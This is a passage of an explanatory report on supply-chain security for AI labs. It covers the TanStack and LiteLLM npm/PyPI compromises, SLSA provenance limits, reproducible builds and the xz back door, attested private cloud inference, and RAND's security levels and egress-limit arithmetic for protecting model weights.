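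Other signs were more useful. The workflow's tests had detected a problem and both runs that published malware failed, but the stolen token had bypassed the publishing step, which was supposed to run only after the tests passed. SLSA argues that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes, but standard tools for checking provenance don't check whether a run succeeded. The malicious files were also about 3.7 times their normal size, and the timing of the releases was unusual. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) shows that most of the affected packages had not had a good release since 15 March, and then each received two malicious ones within minutes.

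The TanStack case also slightly weakens the argument for short-lived tokens. Expiry after a few minutes stops someone who finds the token in a log the next day from using it, but an attacker whose code is running in the build can use the token while it is still valid.

### The dispute over Level 3

Several reports stated that the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. *The TanStack packages were malicious* calls this the first documented case on npm. If the reports were right about the level, attackers would have defeated the highest level of the build track.

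SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. At Level 3, one run must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another run uses, and a build must not be able to access the signing secrets. TanStack's build allowed both. SLSA concluded that a platform meeting Level 3 would have blocked this route.

SLSA is right about the definition. Level 3's requirements are explicit, and GitHub's shared cache plainly didn't meet them in this case. However, SLSA's conclusion is close to true by definition, since any platform on which this attack works fails to qualify as Level 3. The incident therefore can't show how well Level 3 works in practice, which would require evidence from attacks on platforms that do qualify.

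The attestations named GitHub's hosted machines as the builder. A consumer who had listed that builder at Level 2 and required Level 3 would have rejected the malicious packages. Few people would keep such a policy for long, because it would also have rejected every genuine TanStack package built that way.

Developers on GitHub can reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own build steps. SLSA acknowledges that this moves trust from individual developers to whoever controls the shared workflow. Far fewer people have that control, but an attacker who compromised one of them could affect many projects.

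SLSA also acknowledged that its standard does not cover the setting that let a stranger's code run with the project's permissions, and that attackers can use the same misconfiguration to steal publishing credentials without touching a build. Provenance also cannot establish that the publisher meant to run the code that ran. Once an attacker's code is inside a trusted workflow, SLSA wrote, "the evidence is accurate, but the build was not what the producer intended."

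*The TanStack packages were malicious* reaches much the same view despite its claim about Level 3, so the disagreement is mainly about the label. Its author, who builds an open-source tool for controlling what AI agents do, thinks that provenance worked as intended and that companies also need to monitor how code behaves when it runs. The author has an interest in that conclusion, but TanStack's failed runs and oversized files support it.

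After the attack, TanStack removed the risky trigger, pinned all its GitHub Actions to commit hashes, and added automated scanning of its workflows. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the project also published a detailed post-mortem, which revealed that the attack depended on three separate weaknesses.

### What LiteLLM's signature proved in October

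The attackers who used TanStack's pipeline never had permission to change its release code. In October, LiteLLM's attacker had a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and could change almost anything.

In the spring, Dholakia explained in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that signed container images would let users check independently that the images came from the company. LiteLLM said its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release, version 1.107.0. Checking the signature would therefore have correctly confirmed that the images came from the company, but it would not have revealed the malware.

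It is unclear whether LiteLLM had added SLSA provenance by then, but even Build Level 3 would not have helped. According to Wang, the attacker changed the repository that controls releases so that it fetched the package from a malicious repository. A Level 3 platform would have isolated the run and protected its signing secrets, but it would still have run the attacker's instructions. SLSA's advice on verification assumes an attacker who can start a build and publish to the registry but can't write to the source repository. LiteLLM's attacker could also write to the source repository.

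A stricter consumer policy might have caught the release, depending on how LiteLLM set the address of the package's repository. If an engineer entered the address when starting a release, it would have been an external parameter, and a consumer expecting the usual address would have refused the package. Wang's account suggests that the address was in a file instead, because the attacker had to push a change to alter it. In that case, the external parameters would have looked normal. The malicious repository might also have appeared in the list of dependencies, but the platform doesn't have to make that list complete, and checking it is optional.

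The Source Track looks more promising. The attacker had to switch off the release repository's restrictions before changing it. Under the Source Track, any change made while a rule is off breaks that rule's continuity, and continuity has to start again from a later version. A consumer who required Source Level 3 for the release repository could have refused a package built from the attacker's change without waiting for LiteLLM to discover the attack.

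That would have required GitHub, or a tool added to it, to issue source attestations that the organisation's owner couldn't alter. Consumers would also have had to demand these attestations for both LiteLLM's release repository and the repository containing the package's code. Neither condition is unusual, but both need work from people other than LiteLLM.

The bigger weakness is that the attacker might have adapted. Besides the owner's token, they had the tokens of two engineers. An owner can normally decide who may approve changes, so the attacker could perhaps have made both engineers approvers, proposed the malicious change from one account and approved it from the other. Source Level 4 requires two trusted people, but a repository can check only accounts. The record might then have shown a properly reviewed change with no rules broken, unless adding the approvers counted as a break.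 Source attestations would probably have stopped the actual attack, but it is much less certain that they would have stopped this version of it.

Recovering from such an attack is also awkward. LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October but did not add the new key's fingerprint to its incident report until 30 October, when it also noted that the change now showed as verified on GitHub. During that week, a careful user had to decide whether a new key from a recently compromised organisation was genuine. Keyless signing, which LiteLLM adopted in November, avoids this problem because there is no stored key to replace.

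### Obstacles to adoption

SLSA describes Build Level 3 as suitable for most software releases but usually requiring significant changes to existing build platforms. A volunteer who maintains a small library can't make those changes and has to wait for GitHub or another host to make them.

*Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework for Software Supply Chain Security* (Tamanna et al., 2024) examines 1,523 issues about SLSA from 233 GitHub repositories. The researchers used software to group the issues by topic, then interpreted them. The two main obstacles were complex implementation and unclear communication. Developers asked for simpler ways to generate and check provenance, and for more specific documentation. The sample covers only projects that had already taken an interest in SLSA, so it can't show how many others had never heard of it or had decided it wasn't worth the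 effort.

For consumers, the problem is the number of packages. The median GitHub project in the npm study by He and colleagues had 150 transitive dependencies. To check them all, a company would need to know the expected repository and builder for each, and to investigate whenever a maintainer moved a project or changed its build system. Many of the packages would have no attestation. The SLSA project acknowledges that few organisations can check every attestation in their dependency graph and, in its draft advice, that almost everyone will need exceptions.

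To reduce the work, a trusted party can check the attestations and publish a single signed summary, but a mistake or break-in at that party would affect everyone who relied on its summaries. A lab could instead do the checks once at its own private mirror, so that all its developers and build machines can rely on the result.

### Signing model weights

The same methods work for models. OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool computes a hash for each of a model's files and signs the list of hashes, either with a stored key or through Sigstore. The server that loads the model can recompute the hashes and compare them with the signed list. At two gigabytes a second, hashing a large model such as Grok-1, which is 318 gigabytes, would take less than three minutes.

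NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its catalogue. The frontier labs do not say in descriptions of their serving stacks whether they sign the weights they do not release, although a lab could easily do so without disclosing it.

Signing model weights would protect against someone altering them in storage after training, provided that every inference server checked the signature and the attacker couldn't sign a replacement. It wouldn't prevent theft, because a stolen copy works without the check. It also wouldn't reveal tampering before signing. If a malicious package changed a model during training, the lab would sign the altered weights and its servers would accept them.

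An attestation for the training run could narrow that gap by recording the code, the datasets and the starting checkpoint. It would be harder to produce than one for an ordinary package because large training jobs stop and resume from checkpoints, and each checkpoint would need its own record. The attestation would help investigators work out which models a compromised package could have affected, even if it couldn't show whether the package had changed them.

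Labs have an advantage over users of TanStack or LiteLLM because they can both issue and check the attestations for their own weights and code. SLSA describes use within a single organisation as the easiest case, since nobody has to decide whether to trust an outside publisher, and cites Google's internal system for authorising software as an example. A lab controls its training cluster, storage and inference servers, so it can make the servers refuse any weights or code without the right attestation. The third-party packages inside that code would still need their own checks.

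## Reproducible builds and independent rebuilding

Anyone who relies on a provenance attestation has to trust the build platform that generated it. Another way to check a package is to rebuild it elsewhere and compare the results.

The comparison is simplest when the build is reproducible. Under the standard definition, in Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the output bit for bit. The environment usually includes the exact versions of all dependencies and the build settings. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* uses the term "verified reproducible build" for one that an independent party has recreated. A reproducible build gives users little protection if nobody has checked it.

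### Comparing two builds

Suppose a project releases version 2.1 of a small library, and Mei, who has no connection with the project, wants to check it:

1. The project's build server compiles the source code and publishes a file whose hash begins with 4e7a.
2. Mei downloads the same source code and builds it on a separate computer, following the project's instructions.
3. If Mei's file has the same hash, the two files are identical, so nobody has tampered with just one of the builds.
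4. If an attacker has added malware on the project's server, Mei's clean build will have a different hash, perhaps one that begins with 91c0.

A mismatch doesn't show which build is wrong, since Mei's own computer could be the infected one. But if three other people also get 91c0, the project's server is probably the infected one. To go unnoticed, the attacker would have to tamper with every builder's computer in the same way.

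### Harmless differences

Two untampered builds of the same source code often differ for trivial reasons. heise's *Debian 14* lists timestamps, random build IDs and file order as typical causes. The table adds other common causes and the usual fixes.

| Cause | How it changes the output | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | The compiler writes the time of the build into the file | Use a fixed date, such as that of the last change to the source |
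| File order | The packing tool takes files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the files first |
| Folder paths | The program records the folder where somebody built it | Always build in the same folder, or remove the path |
| Parallel work | Tasks finish in a different order, or the program records the number of processor cores | Sort the results and fix the number of cores |
| Random build IDs | Each build gets a new number | Calculate the ID from the contents |
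| Details of the machine | The program records the version of the operating system | Hide these details from the build |

Each remedy makes the remaining mismatches more informative. If a package has never reproduced, another mismatch is no reason for alarm.

### The xz back door

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered a back door in the compression tool xz. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent three years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer and adding the malicious code piece by piece. The back door could have let an attacker run commands on affected Linux machines through ssh, the standard program for logging in remotely. Normally ssh doesn't use xz, but Debian and Fedora had modified it to load another library, which in turn loaded xz.

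Freund found the back door in xz by accident. The original report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), describes ssh logins that were about half a second slow and used too much processing power, as well as errors from a memory-checking tool. Freund first suspected Debian's package, but then found that the attacker had tampered with xz itself.

The public xz repository contained part of the malicious code, disguised as test files, but not the part that activated it. That part was only in the release archives, the bundles of source code that maintainers prepare for others to build from. Many Linux distributions built xz from these archives, so reviewers who read only the repository could not see all the code that ran.

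An ordinary rebuild would not have revealed this, because a second builder who started from the same archive would have run the same hidden instructions and produced the same infected file.

Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown a difference, but that alone would probably not have alarmed anyone, because maintainers often add manuals and ready-made setup scripts to their archives so that people can build the software with fewer tools. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes the more useful approach of building the program once from the archive and once from the repository, then comparing the results. If the additions are harmless, both builds should produce the same program.

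Malka tried this on the malicious version, using the Linux distribution NixOS, and the two results were identical because the back door checked the type of system and did not add itself to NixOS builds. When Malka simulated the conditions it checked for, the library built from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger than the other. The method would therefore have detected the back door on a system that the attacker had targeted, but not on NixOS.

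The PostgreSQL database project has solved this problem by making its release archives reproducible, so anyone can confirm that an archive came from the repository. Neither comparison would catch an attacker who put all the malicious code in the repository. That would have been riskier for Jia Tan, because more people read the repository than the release archives, but a busy project's maintainers might still have missed it.

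### Rebuilding Nix and Debian

Nix, the package manager behind NixOS, builds each package from a recipe that names all its inputs, in an environment that hides everything else. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The experiment used 17 snapshots of the Nix collection dating from July 2017 to April 2023, and compared the result of each of its 709,816 builds with the file that Nix's official servers had produced at the time.

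More than 99% of the builds succeeded in every snapshot. The share that matched bit for bit ranged from 69 to 91% and generally rose over the years, apart from a sharp fall in June 2020. Only 6% of Python packages matched in that snapshot, because an update to pip had changed how it compiled Python files. By April 2023, 98% of Python packages matched. The share for Haskell packages stayed at around 60%.

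Malka and colleagues also searched the differences in 86,317 mismatched packages for common causes. Dates appeared in 14.8% of them, environment variables and build IDs in 2.2% each, and details of the machine in 1.3%. Together, these best-known causes explained less than a fifth of the mismatches. Many packages seem to become reproducible by accident. In a random sample of 100 fixes, 93 did not mention reproducibility, and most were routine updates.

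The experiment tested one build step at a time. For each package, the researchers downloaded the compiler and other dependencies from Nix's official store instead of rebuilding them. If an attacker had tampered with a compiler in that store, the official build and the rebuild could have contained the same malware and still matched.

Debian, one of the oldest Linux distributions, has gone further by requiring new packages to be reproducible before they enter "testing", the collection that becomes the next stable version. Gevers (2026) announced in *Re: bits from the release team* that Debian's software had enforced this rule since 9 May. The software also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that Debian's rebuild service, which uses a record from each original build to recreate its environment,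 reproduced more than 98% of builds at the time.

Maintainers can ask for exceptions. Debian (2026), the release team's working file, lists one that autumn for the package bpftune on a single type of processor. The rule seems practical so far, but it would not have stopped the xz backdoor. Debian had imported the malicious release archive as its source, so its rebuild service would have started from the same archive.

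### Python packages

Reproducing packages from PyPI is much harder. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich, White and their colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 popular pure-Python releases with two automated tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild. The work took about 24 days on one computer.

| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a package | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
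| Matched PyPI's file bit for bit | 1,092 | 1,131 |
| Share of rebuilt packages that matched | 15.4% | 19.1% |

Only about one in ten releases overall therefore matched with either tool. Macaron could not identify the source repository in 1,400 cases, about 42% of its failures. Neither tool is a ready-made check on LiteLLM. OSS Rebuild didn't support the build system of version 1.83.13, and Macaron failed on a test version of 1.84.0 because it couldn't get a tool the build required.

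A provenance attestation can help a rebuilder find the source, but it can also name the wrong commit to rebuild from. For one version of the testing library freezegun, the attestation named the commit that had started the release process, which then made another commit to update the version number. Macaron rebuilt from the earlier commit and produced version 1.5.1 instead of 1.5.2.

Most differences between rebuilt and published packages were in descriptive files, for example in the name and version of the build tool. Dietrich and White developed a program that ignores such differences but still compares the code. Among the rebuilds whose source they could match to the published package, it accepted 60.2% of Macaron's and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's, or about 34% and 42% of all the releases they started with. However, somebody has to write the rules for which differences are harmless, and an attacker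 will look for mistakes in them.

The gap between 98% for Python packages in Nix and less than 20% on PyPI is probably due to differences in build records rather than code quality. Nix keeps the full recipe for every build, whereas an outsider rebuilding a PyPI package has to guess which tools and versions its publisher used. Better records would help a great deal. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since the Nix experiment averaged little more than a minute per build.

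### GPU code and model weights

These figures largely exclude the packages that matter most to an AI lab. Dietrich and White left out 1,731 releases with compiled parts because neither tool can build them. PyTorch also has compiled parts, including code for several generations of GPU. The Nix experiment grouped packages by programming language, so it has no separate rate for GPU software. The evidence therefore doesn't show how often outsiders can reproduce the main machine-learning packages, which is an important gap.

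Closed-source libraries are harder to verify. PyTorch relies on NVIDIA's cuDNN to run neural networks quickly, and NVIDIA does not publish cuDNN's source code. A lab can pin cuDNN by hash to confirm it has the file NVIDIA released, but it can't rebuild that file. It could still build the open-source parts of PyTorch on two separate systems, with the same copy of cuDNN in both, and compare the results. This could expose tampering with PyTorch's build system, which security researchers showed in 2023 was possible, but not tampering at NVIDIA.

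Rebuilding is also not a practical way to check a frontier model's weights. A lab would have to repeat the whole training run, at enormous expense, and small differences in the order of GPU calculations can change the result even without tampering.

### What rebuilders could have caught

An independent rebuilder is an organisation that builds other people's packages on its own systems and publishes the results. According to SLSA, a poisoned cache like the one in TanStack's pipeline would not spread to a rebuilder, because the rebuilder does not share that pipeline. Users can compare the project's package with the rebuilder's, or install the rebuilder's instead.

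The table lists what would have happened if someone had tried to rebuild each of six malicious releases, assuming that genuine versions of each package could normally be reproduced.

| Malicious release | Likely result of a rebuild |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Mismatch, because the malware was not in the project's source on GitHub |
| Lightning, April 2026 | No matching release on GitHub to rebuild |
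| TanStack, May 2026 | Mismatch, because the malware came through the build cache |
| Mistral's Python package, May 2026 | No source code for that version |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Mismatch if the rebuilder used LiteLLM's usual source; a match if it followed the attacker's altered release instructions |
| xz, 2024 | A match from the release archive; a mismatch from the repository, but only on a targeted system |

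This is a better record than provenance alone would have had, since TanStack's attestations were valid. But the PyPI experiment shows that the assumption behind the table is generous. The rebuild also has to finish before anyone installs the package. PyPI and npm removed the 2026 releases within hours, so a rebuild the next day would have protected only people who were already delaying their updates.

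Reproducible builds don't protect against malicious code in the source. If an attacker persuades a maintainer to accept harmful code, every honest rebuilder will compile it. Accidental flaws are also reproduced. Any number of people could have rebuilt the faulty version of redis-py and obtained identical files, all of which could mix up users' data.

Users also lack convenient ways to benefit from rebuilding. Malka and colleagues argue that users need signed results from several independent builders, stores of ready-made packages, and installers that automatically check the packages against those results. With few exceptions, these don't exist yet. A large lab could set up its own version of this system by rebuilding its most sensitive dependencies before they enter its private mirror.

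### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Rebuilding a package doesn't tell users what is running on a company's servers. For that, the server needs a trustworthy way to report its software. Apple designed such a system for the AI features on its devices that need larger models than a phone can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process:

1. Apple adds the hashes of all the code that its servers may run to a public log, from which it cannot remove an entry without detection.
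2. Security hardware in each server measures the software that is running and signs a report, called a remote attestation.
3. The user's device compares the report with the public log.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only the approved servers can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production build within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the relevant software updates are available. Researchers can download these images and run them in a virtual machine on a Mac, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. The company offers up to $100,000 to anyone who can make a server run unattested code.

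Outsiders can't rebuild the whole image and compare the result with Apple's, as they could with a reproducible build, because Apple has released source code for only some components, under a limited licence. They have to study the compiled programs instead, which is slower and makes a subtle back door harder to find. A malicious dependency could also be in use for weeks before the image containing it became public. The log would still preserve evidence that Apple had used that image, and researchers could later search the image for the malicious release.

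Users still have to trust the makers of the security hardware, since a dishonest chip could report the wrong software. They also have to trust the software on their own device, which Apple writes too, to make the comparison honestly. (Apple has published source code for the part that does this.)

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, which use NVIDIA's GPUs and Intel's processors. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple plans to publish all the compiled programs, as before. For components that could leak user data, the attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest manufacturer should not be enough to defeat it. Some protections were missing at the start, and Apple planned to add them over the summer. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google built an open-source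 version of the software that runs underneath Apple's on these machines, so outsiders can read its source code as well as the compiled programs.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google introduced a similar system in November 2025 that gives the public less to inspect. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that Google publishes the hashes of its server programs in a ledger before they handle users' requests. A hash commits Google to one exact file, but someone who doesn't have the file can't tell from the hash what the file does. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the servers' attestations in a later release.

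Google also hired the security firm NCC Group for a review that took 100 person-days. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found strong protection against a rogue employee. They concluded that user data was unlikely to reach outsiders unless Google, "as a whole organization", decided to disclose it. The consultants considered Google's ability to do this unavoidable because Google designs the AI chips and runs the central system that approves each server.

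At the time of the audit, only Google and auditors it had given access to its internal systems could check whether someone had compromised the components. The auditors also found it unclear whether the ledger covered all the settings that affect security. A wrong setting can expose data even when the program is sound, as happened at DeepSeek.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to let users verify the server software behind ChatGPT or Claude. Google's system comes closer, but the examples in Google's *Private AI Compute* are Pixel phone features, such as summaries of recordings, not the Gemini chatbot. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes a design in which a server could prove that it was running the expected code, but not a service for Claude's users. The December 2025 essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* calls it likely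 that OpenAI and Anthropic were building such systems, but cites no announcement from either.

The technology does not seem to be the main obstacle. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that serves a small Llama model through vLLM on standard Intel and NVIDIA hardware and keeps a verifiable log of its software. The steps the prototype added to each request took less than a tenth as long as the model's GPU computation. Frontier models run across many more machines, so this figure may not apply to them.

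The labs have other reasons to hesitate. They would have to publish software they consider a trade secret, and log every change to a service they update constantly. They also monitor conversations for abuse, which is difficult to combine with a promise that nobody at the company can read them. A lab could start by publishing only the names, versions and hashes of the open-source packages in its serving stack. Without attestation, users would have to trust that the list was accurate, but outsiders could check it for known malicious releases.

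## Threat models, isolation and limits on outgoing data

Pinning, attestations and rebuilding are meant to keep malicious packages out. A lab can also assume that one will get in, and arrange its systems so that the package can reach little of value or can't send it anywhere. How far to go depends on who might attack and how capable they are. No lab appears to have reported losing frontier weights through a dependency, so past incidents are a poor guide to this, and labs and governments rely mostly on expert judgement.

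### RAND's five security levels

Much of that judgement goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by an American research organisation. It introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing the protection a lab would need against a stronger class of attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists, and read published accounts of attacks. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. RAND usually required evidence that somebody had used a method, but it also included some that most of the experts who commented thought likely, or that several knew of from unpublished cases.

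Five of the 38 attack vectors in RAND's report involve suppliers. Attackers can exploit an accidental flaw in machine-learning software, or tamper with that software deliberately. They can also compromise the services and equipment a lab uses, the outside code it builds into its own, or a vendor with access to its information. RAND's examples include the fake torchtriton package and the open Ray clusters. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later paper by Nevo, the report's lead author, also lists the two routes through machine-learning software.

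RAND also asked the experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company, on a scale from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). Bribing an insider scored 1 for amateurs and 5 for the most capable states. The scores are structured opinions rather than rates calculated from counted attempts and successes. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND used a rough midpoint of their answers. Their views on supply-chain attacks varied widely. An attack counted as a success if it achieved a useful step towards the weights, which is much easier than stealing them.

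The table gives RAND's example requirements for third-party software. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it asks of third-party software |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Check the reputation of important software before adopting it; normally install updates within two weeks |
| SL2 | A skilled individual with up to $10,000 | Review suppliers' security; install security updates within 7 days on employees' devices and 21 days in production |
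| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million, or an insider | Keep an inventory of all software; hold suppliers with sensitive access to the lab's own standard; install critical fixes within 2 days on devices and 7 in production |
| SL4 | A state operation with 100 people and up to $10 million | Run only approved programs; require SLSA Level 3 for all software and check its dependencies separately |
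| SL5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Use only software from the lab itself or an extremely reliable source |

RAND set deadlines for installing updates but no minimum age for new releases. A lab can impose a minimum age and still meet the deadlines. A three-day delay fits within SL1's two weeks, and the tight deadlines at SL3 apply to critical security fixes, which a sensible delay policy exempts.

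Third-party software becomes a serious obstacle at SL4. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies, and thought that securing or replacing these platforms would take a very large effort. A framework such as PyTorch runs in the same process as the weights, so securing only the software around it would not solve the problem. RAND thought that no one could achieve SL5 in 2024.

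The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights, so a lab could meet one of them and still have weak protection for its users' conversations or its training data.

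### Work on SL5 since 2024

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for the top level, SL5. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and chips, and covers sabotage as well as theft.

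In one proposed design, a lab develops and trains its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines on that network that run only tested and signed code. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Experiments run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments where code needs less review.

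This would work well against the kind of malware seen in 2026. A malicious package in an experiment would have no weights on its machine to steal and no internet connection through which to send any password it found. An attacker would need malware that could cross into an enclave and then get data out of a closed network, which is far harder than publishing a malicious version of Axios.

The draft covers open-source packages in much less detail than hardware and incoming data. It recommends that labs use contracts to pass their security requirements down to their suppliers' suppliers. A chip maker can sign such a contract, but the volunteers who maintain a free library have no reason to, because they have sold the lab nothing. The remaining options are to review the library or write a replacement, and the draft recommends custom development where the risk from a supplier is unacceptable.

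*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. These techniques are often small enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and they are scattered across code, documents and people's memories. The paper's main recommendation is to divide up the information so that few people or machines hold all of it. This would also limit what a malicious package on one researcher's laptop could steal. Such a package might otherwise copy a valuable training method from a code repository without accessing the weights.

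### Least privilege and approval by two people

Least privilege means giving each person, program and machine only the access its job requires. An inference server has to read the weights, but it doesn't need to change the master copy, open the billing database or connect to arbitrary websites. A malicious library inside that server could still read the weights in memory, but it would have few ways to send them out and no way to alter what other servers load.

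The same principle applies to employees, because malware on a laptop can usually do whatever its owner can. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, through an interface that limits the code's output, and at most 20 people copy the weights. Some of its experts wanted far fewer people to have access, but others thought such cuts unnecessary or impractical.

Labs can also separate build credentials from production credentials. For example, the build server's key might only allow it to add finished programs to a store, and the production servers' key might only allow them to read from it. Malware in the build then can't log in to the machines that hold users' data, but it can still tamper with the program being built, which production will then run. Labs that separate keys therefore also need a check between the build and the release.

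One such check is approval by two people, which RAND asks for at SL3 for any change to sensitive code. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass it, as LiteLLM's attacker did with the owner's token. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours, so that an attacker with several hijacked accounts can't propose and approve a change overnight.

The value of a second approver depends on what that person can see. Copying a model's weights is rare and easy to understand, and a colleague can ask why it is necessary. A routine dependency update may change thousands of lines in dozens of packages, and two people who approve it after glancing at the version numbers have checked very little.

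### Allowlists and confidential computing

An allowlist lets a machine run only the programs on the list. It can stop malware that arrives as a separate program, such as a cryptocurrency miner. A malicious release of an approved package will get through unless the list identifies packages by hash, as a strict pin does. The list also has to cover libraries and scripts, because approving Python without restricting what it loads amounts to approving every package written in Python.

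Confidential computing protects weights while they are in use. Encryption protects them in storage and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt them before it can use them, and other privileged software on the machine may then be able to read them. A trusted execution environment is a part of the hardware that keeps such software out. For SL4, RAND wants this environment to create the decryption key itself, never release it, and run only audited and signed code that outputs only the model's answers.

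Confidential computing stops dependencies that run outside the protected environment from reading the weights in memory, but it doesn't protect the weights from dependencies inside. The logging agents on a lab's servers would be outside, so a malicious release of one could no longer read the weights. The inference server and its numerical libraries would be inside, next to the decrypted weights. If the lab unknowingly signed a malicious version of one of those libraries, the hardware would accept it. Confidential computing therefore shortens the list of packages a lab has to trust with its weights, and the lab can review those more carefully.

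RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that labs should adopt confidential computing, although the GPU version wasn't ready for production use in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps two years later. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor's protected environment to isolate their memory, and commercial designs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. Current hardware also doesn't stop someone from combining permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone.

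### The arithmetic of egress limits

An egress limit is meant to slow the removal of model weights if an attacker reaches them. The time a theft takes is the size of the data divided by the permitted rate. If a model's weights take up two terabytes (two million megabytes) and the lab lets no more than 10 megabytes a second leave the cluster, the transfer would take 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours.

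The table compares this with smaller thefts. The last column uses RAND's stricter example for SL4, which limits outgoing data to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For this model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes a second.

| Stolen data | Size | Time at 10 MB a second | Time at 3.2 KB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short conversation | 2 KB | 0.0002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
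| A set of passwords and keys | 20 KB | 0.002 seconds | 6 seconds |
| A million short conversations | 2 GB | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 7 days |
| Model weights | 2 TB | 56 hours | 20 years |

The cap therefore protects weights far better than user data. If data leaves at 10 megabytes a second, a security team would have more than two days to notice the theft of the model, but only a few minutes to stop the theft of a million conversations. It would have no chance of stopping the theft of a password. A stolen password may also let the attacker bypass the cap, if it gives access to another copy of the weights in cloud storage.

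The figure of 56 hours depends on several assumptions:

- **The thief needs all two terabytes.** RAND warns that a compressed copy may work nearly as well, and that part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. It advises labs to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. That would cut the time to less than six hours.
- **The cap covers every exit and every copy.** The same dependency usually runs next to all the copies of a model. If ten clusters each had their own 10-megabyte cap, a thief in all of them could take a different tenth from each, and again finish in less than six hours.
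- **The malware can't change the cap.** RAND recommends enforcing it in hardware, for instance with cables that can't carry data any faster.
- **Somebody notices in time.** LiteLLM's attacker had eleven days inside the company's systems in October, which at this rate would be enough for four complete copies.
- **The weights are much larger than the cluster's normal output.** Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption openly, and say that a lab needs other controls if it doesn't hold.

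The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about egress limits. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Either side may be right, depending on the rate limit and what the cluster is used for. Plain text is roughly four bytes per token, so a limit of 10 megabytes a second would allow about 2.5 million tokens a second, enough for a very large chatbot service. The SL4 limit would allow about 800 tokens a second, which a few dozen simultaneous users could exhaust. A limit that strict could work for a research cluster but is unlikely to work for a busy public service.

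To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results before they leave the enclave, for example by removing the hidden reasoning a model produces before its answer. This would allow a lower cap on outgoing data without blocking useful work.

For user data, restricting where a server can send information is more useful than restricting how fast it can send it. A web server that can connect only to the lab's own cache, database and gateway can't send stolen conversations directly to an attacker's machine, which is the simplest route and one that a rate limit leaves open. Attackers can sometimes get around this restriction by sending data through a service that the lab permits, such as a code-hosting site.

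None of these limits on outgoing data would stop a malicious package from altering a model during training, because the package can do that without sending anything suspicious out of the cluster.

### What the labs promise and what outsiders can check

In 2024, RAND found that labs' voluntary safety policies linked security to a model's capabilities but did not set out concrete security plans. The labs published somewhat more in 2025, and Anthropic was the most specific. When it activated its "AI Safety Level 3" protections in May 2025, it listed two-person approval for access to model weights, allowlists on employees' devices and preliminary limits on outgoing data. It designed these protections mainly to stop attackers without the resources of a major state.

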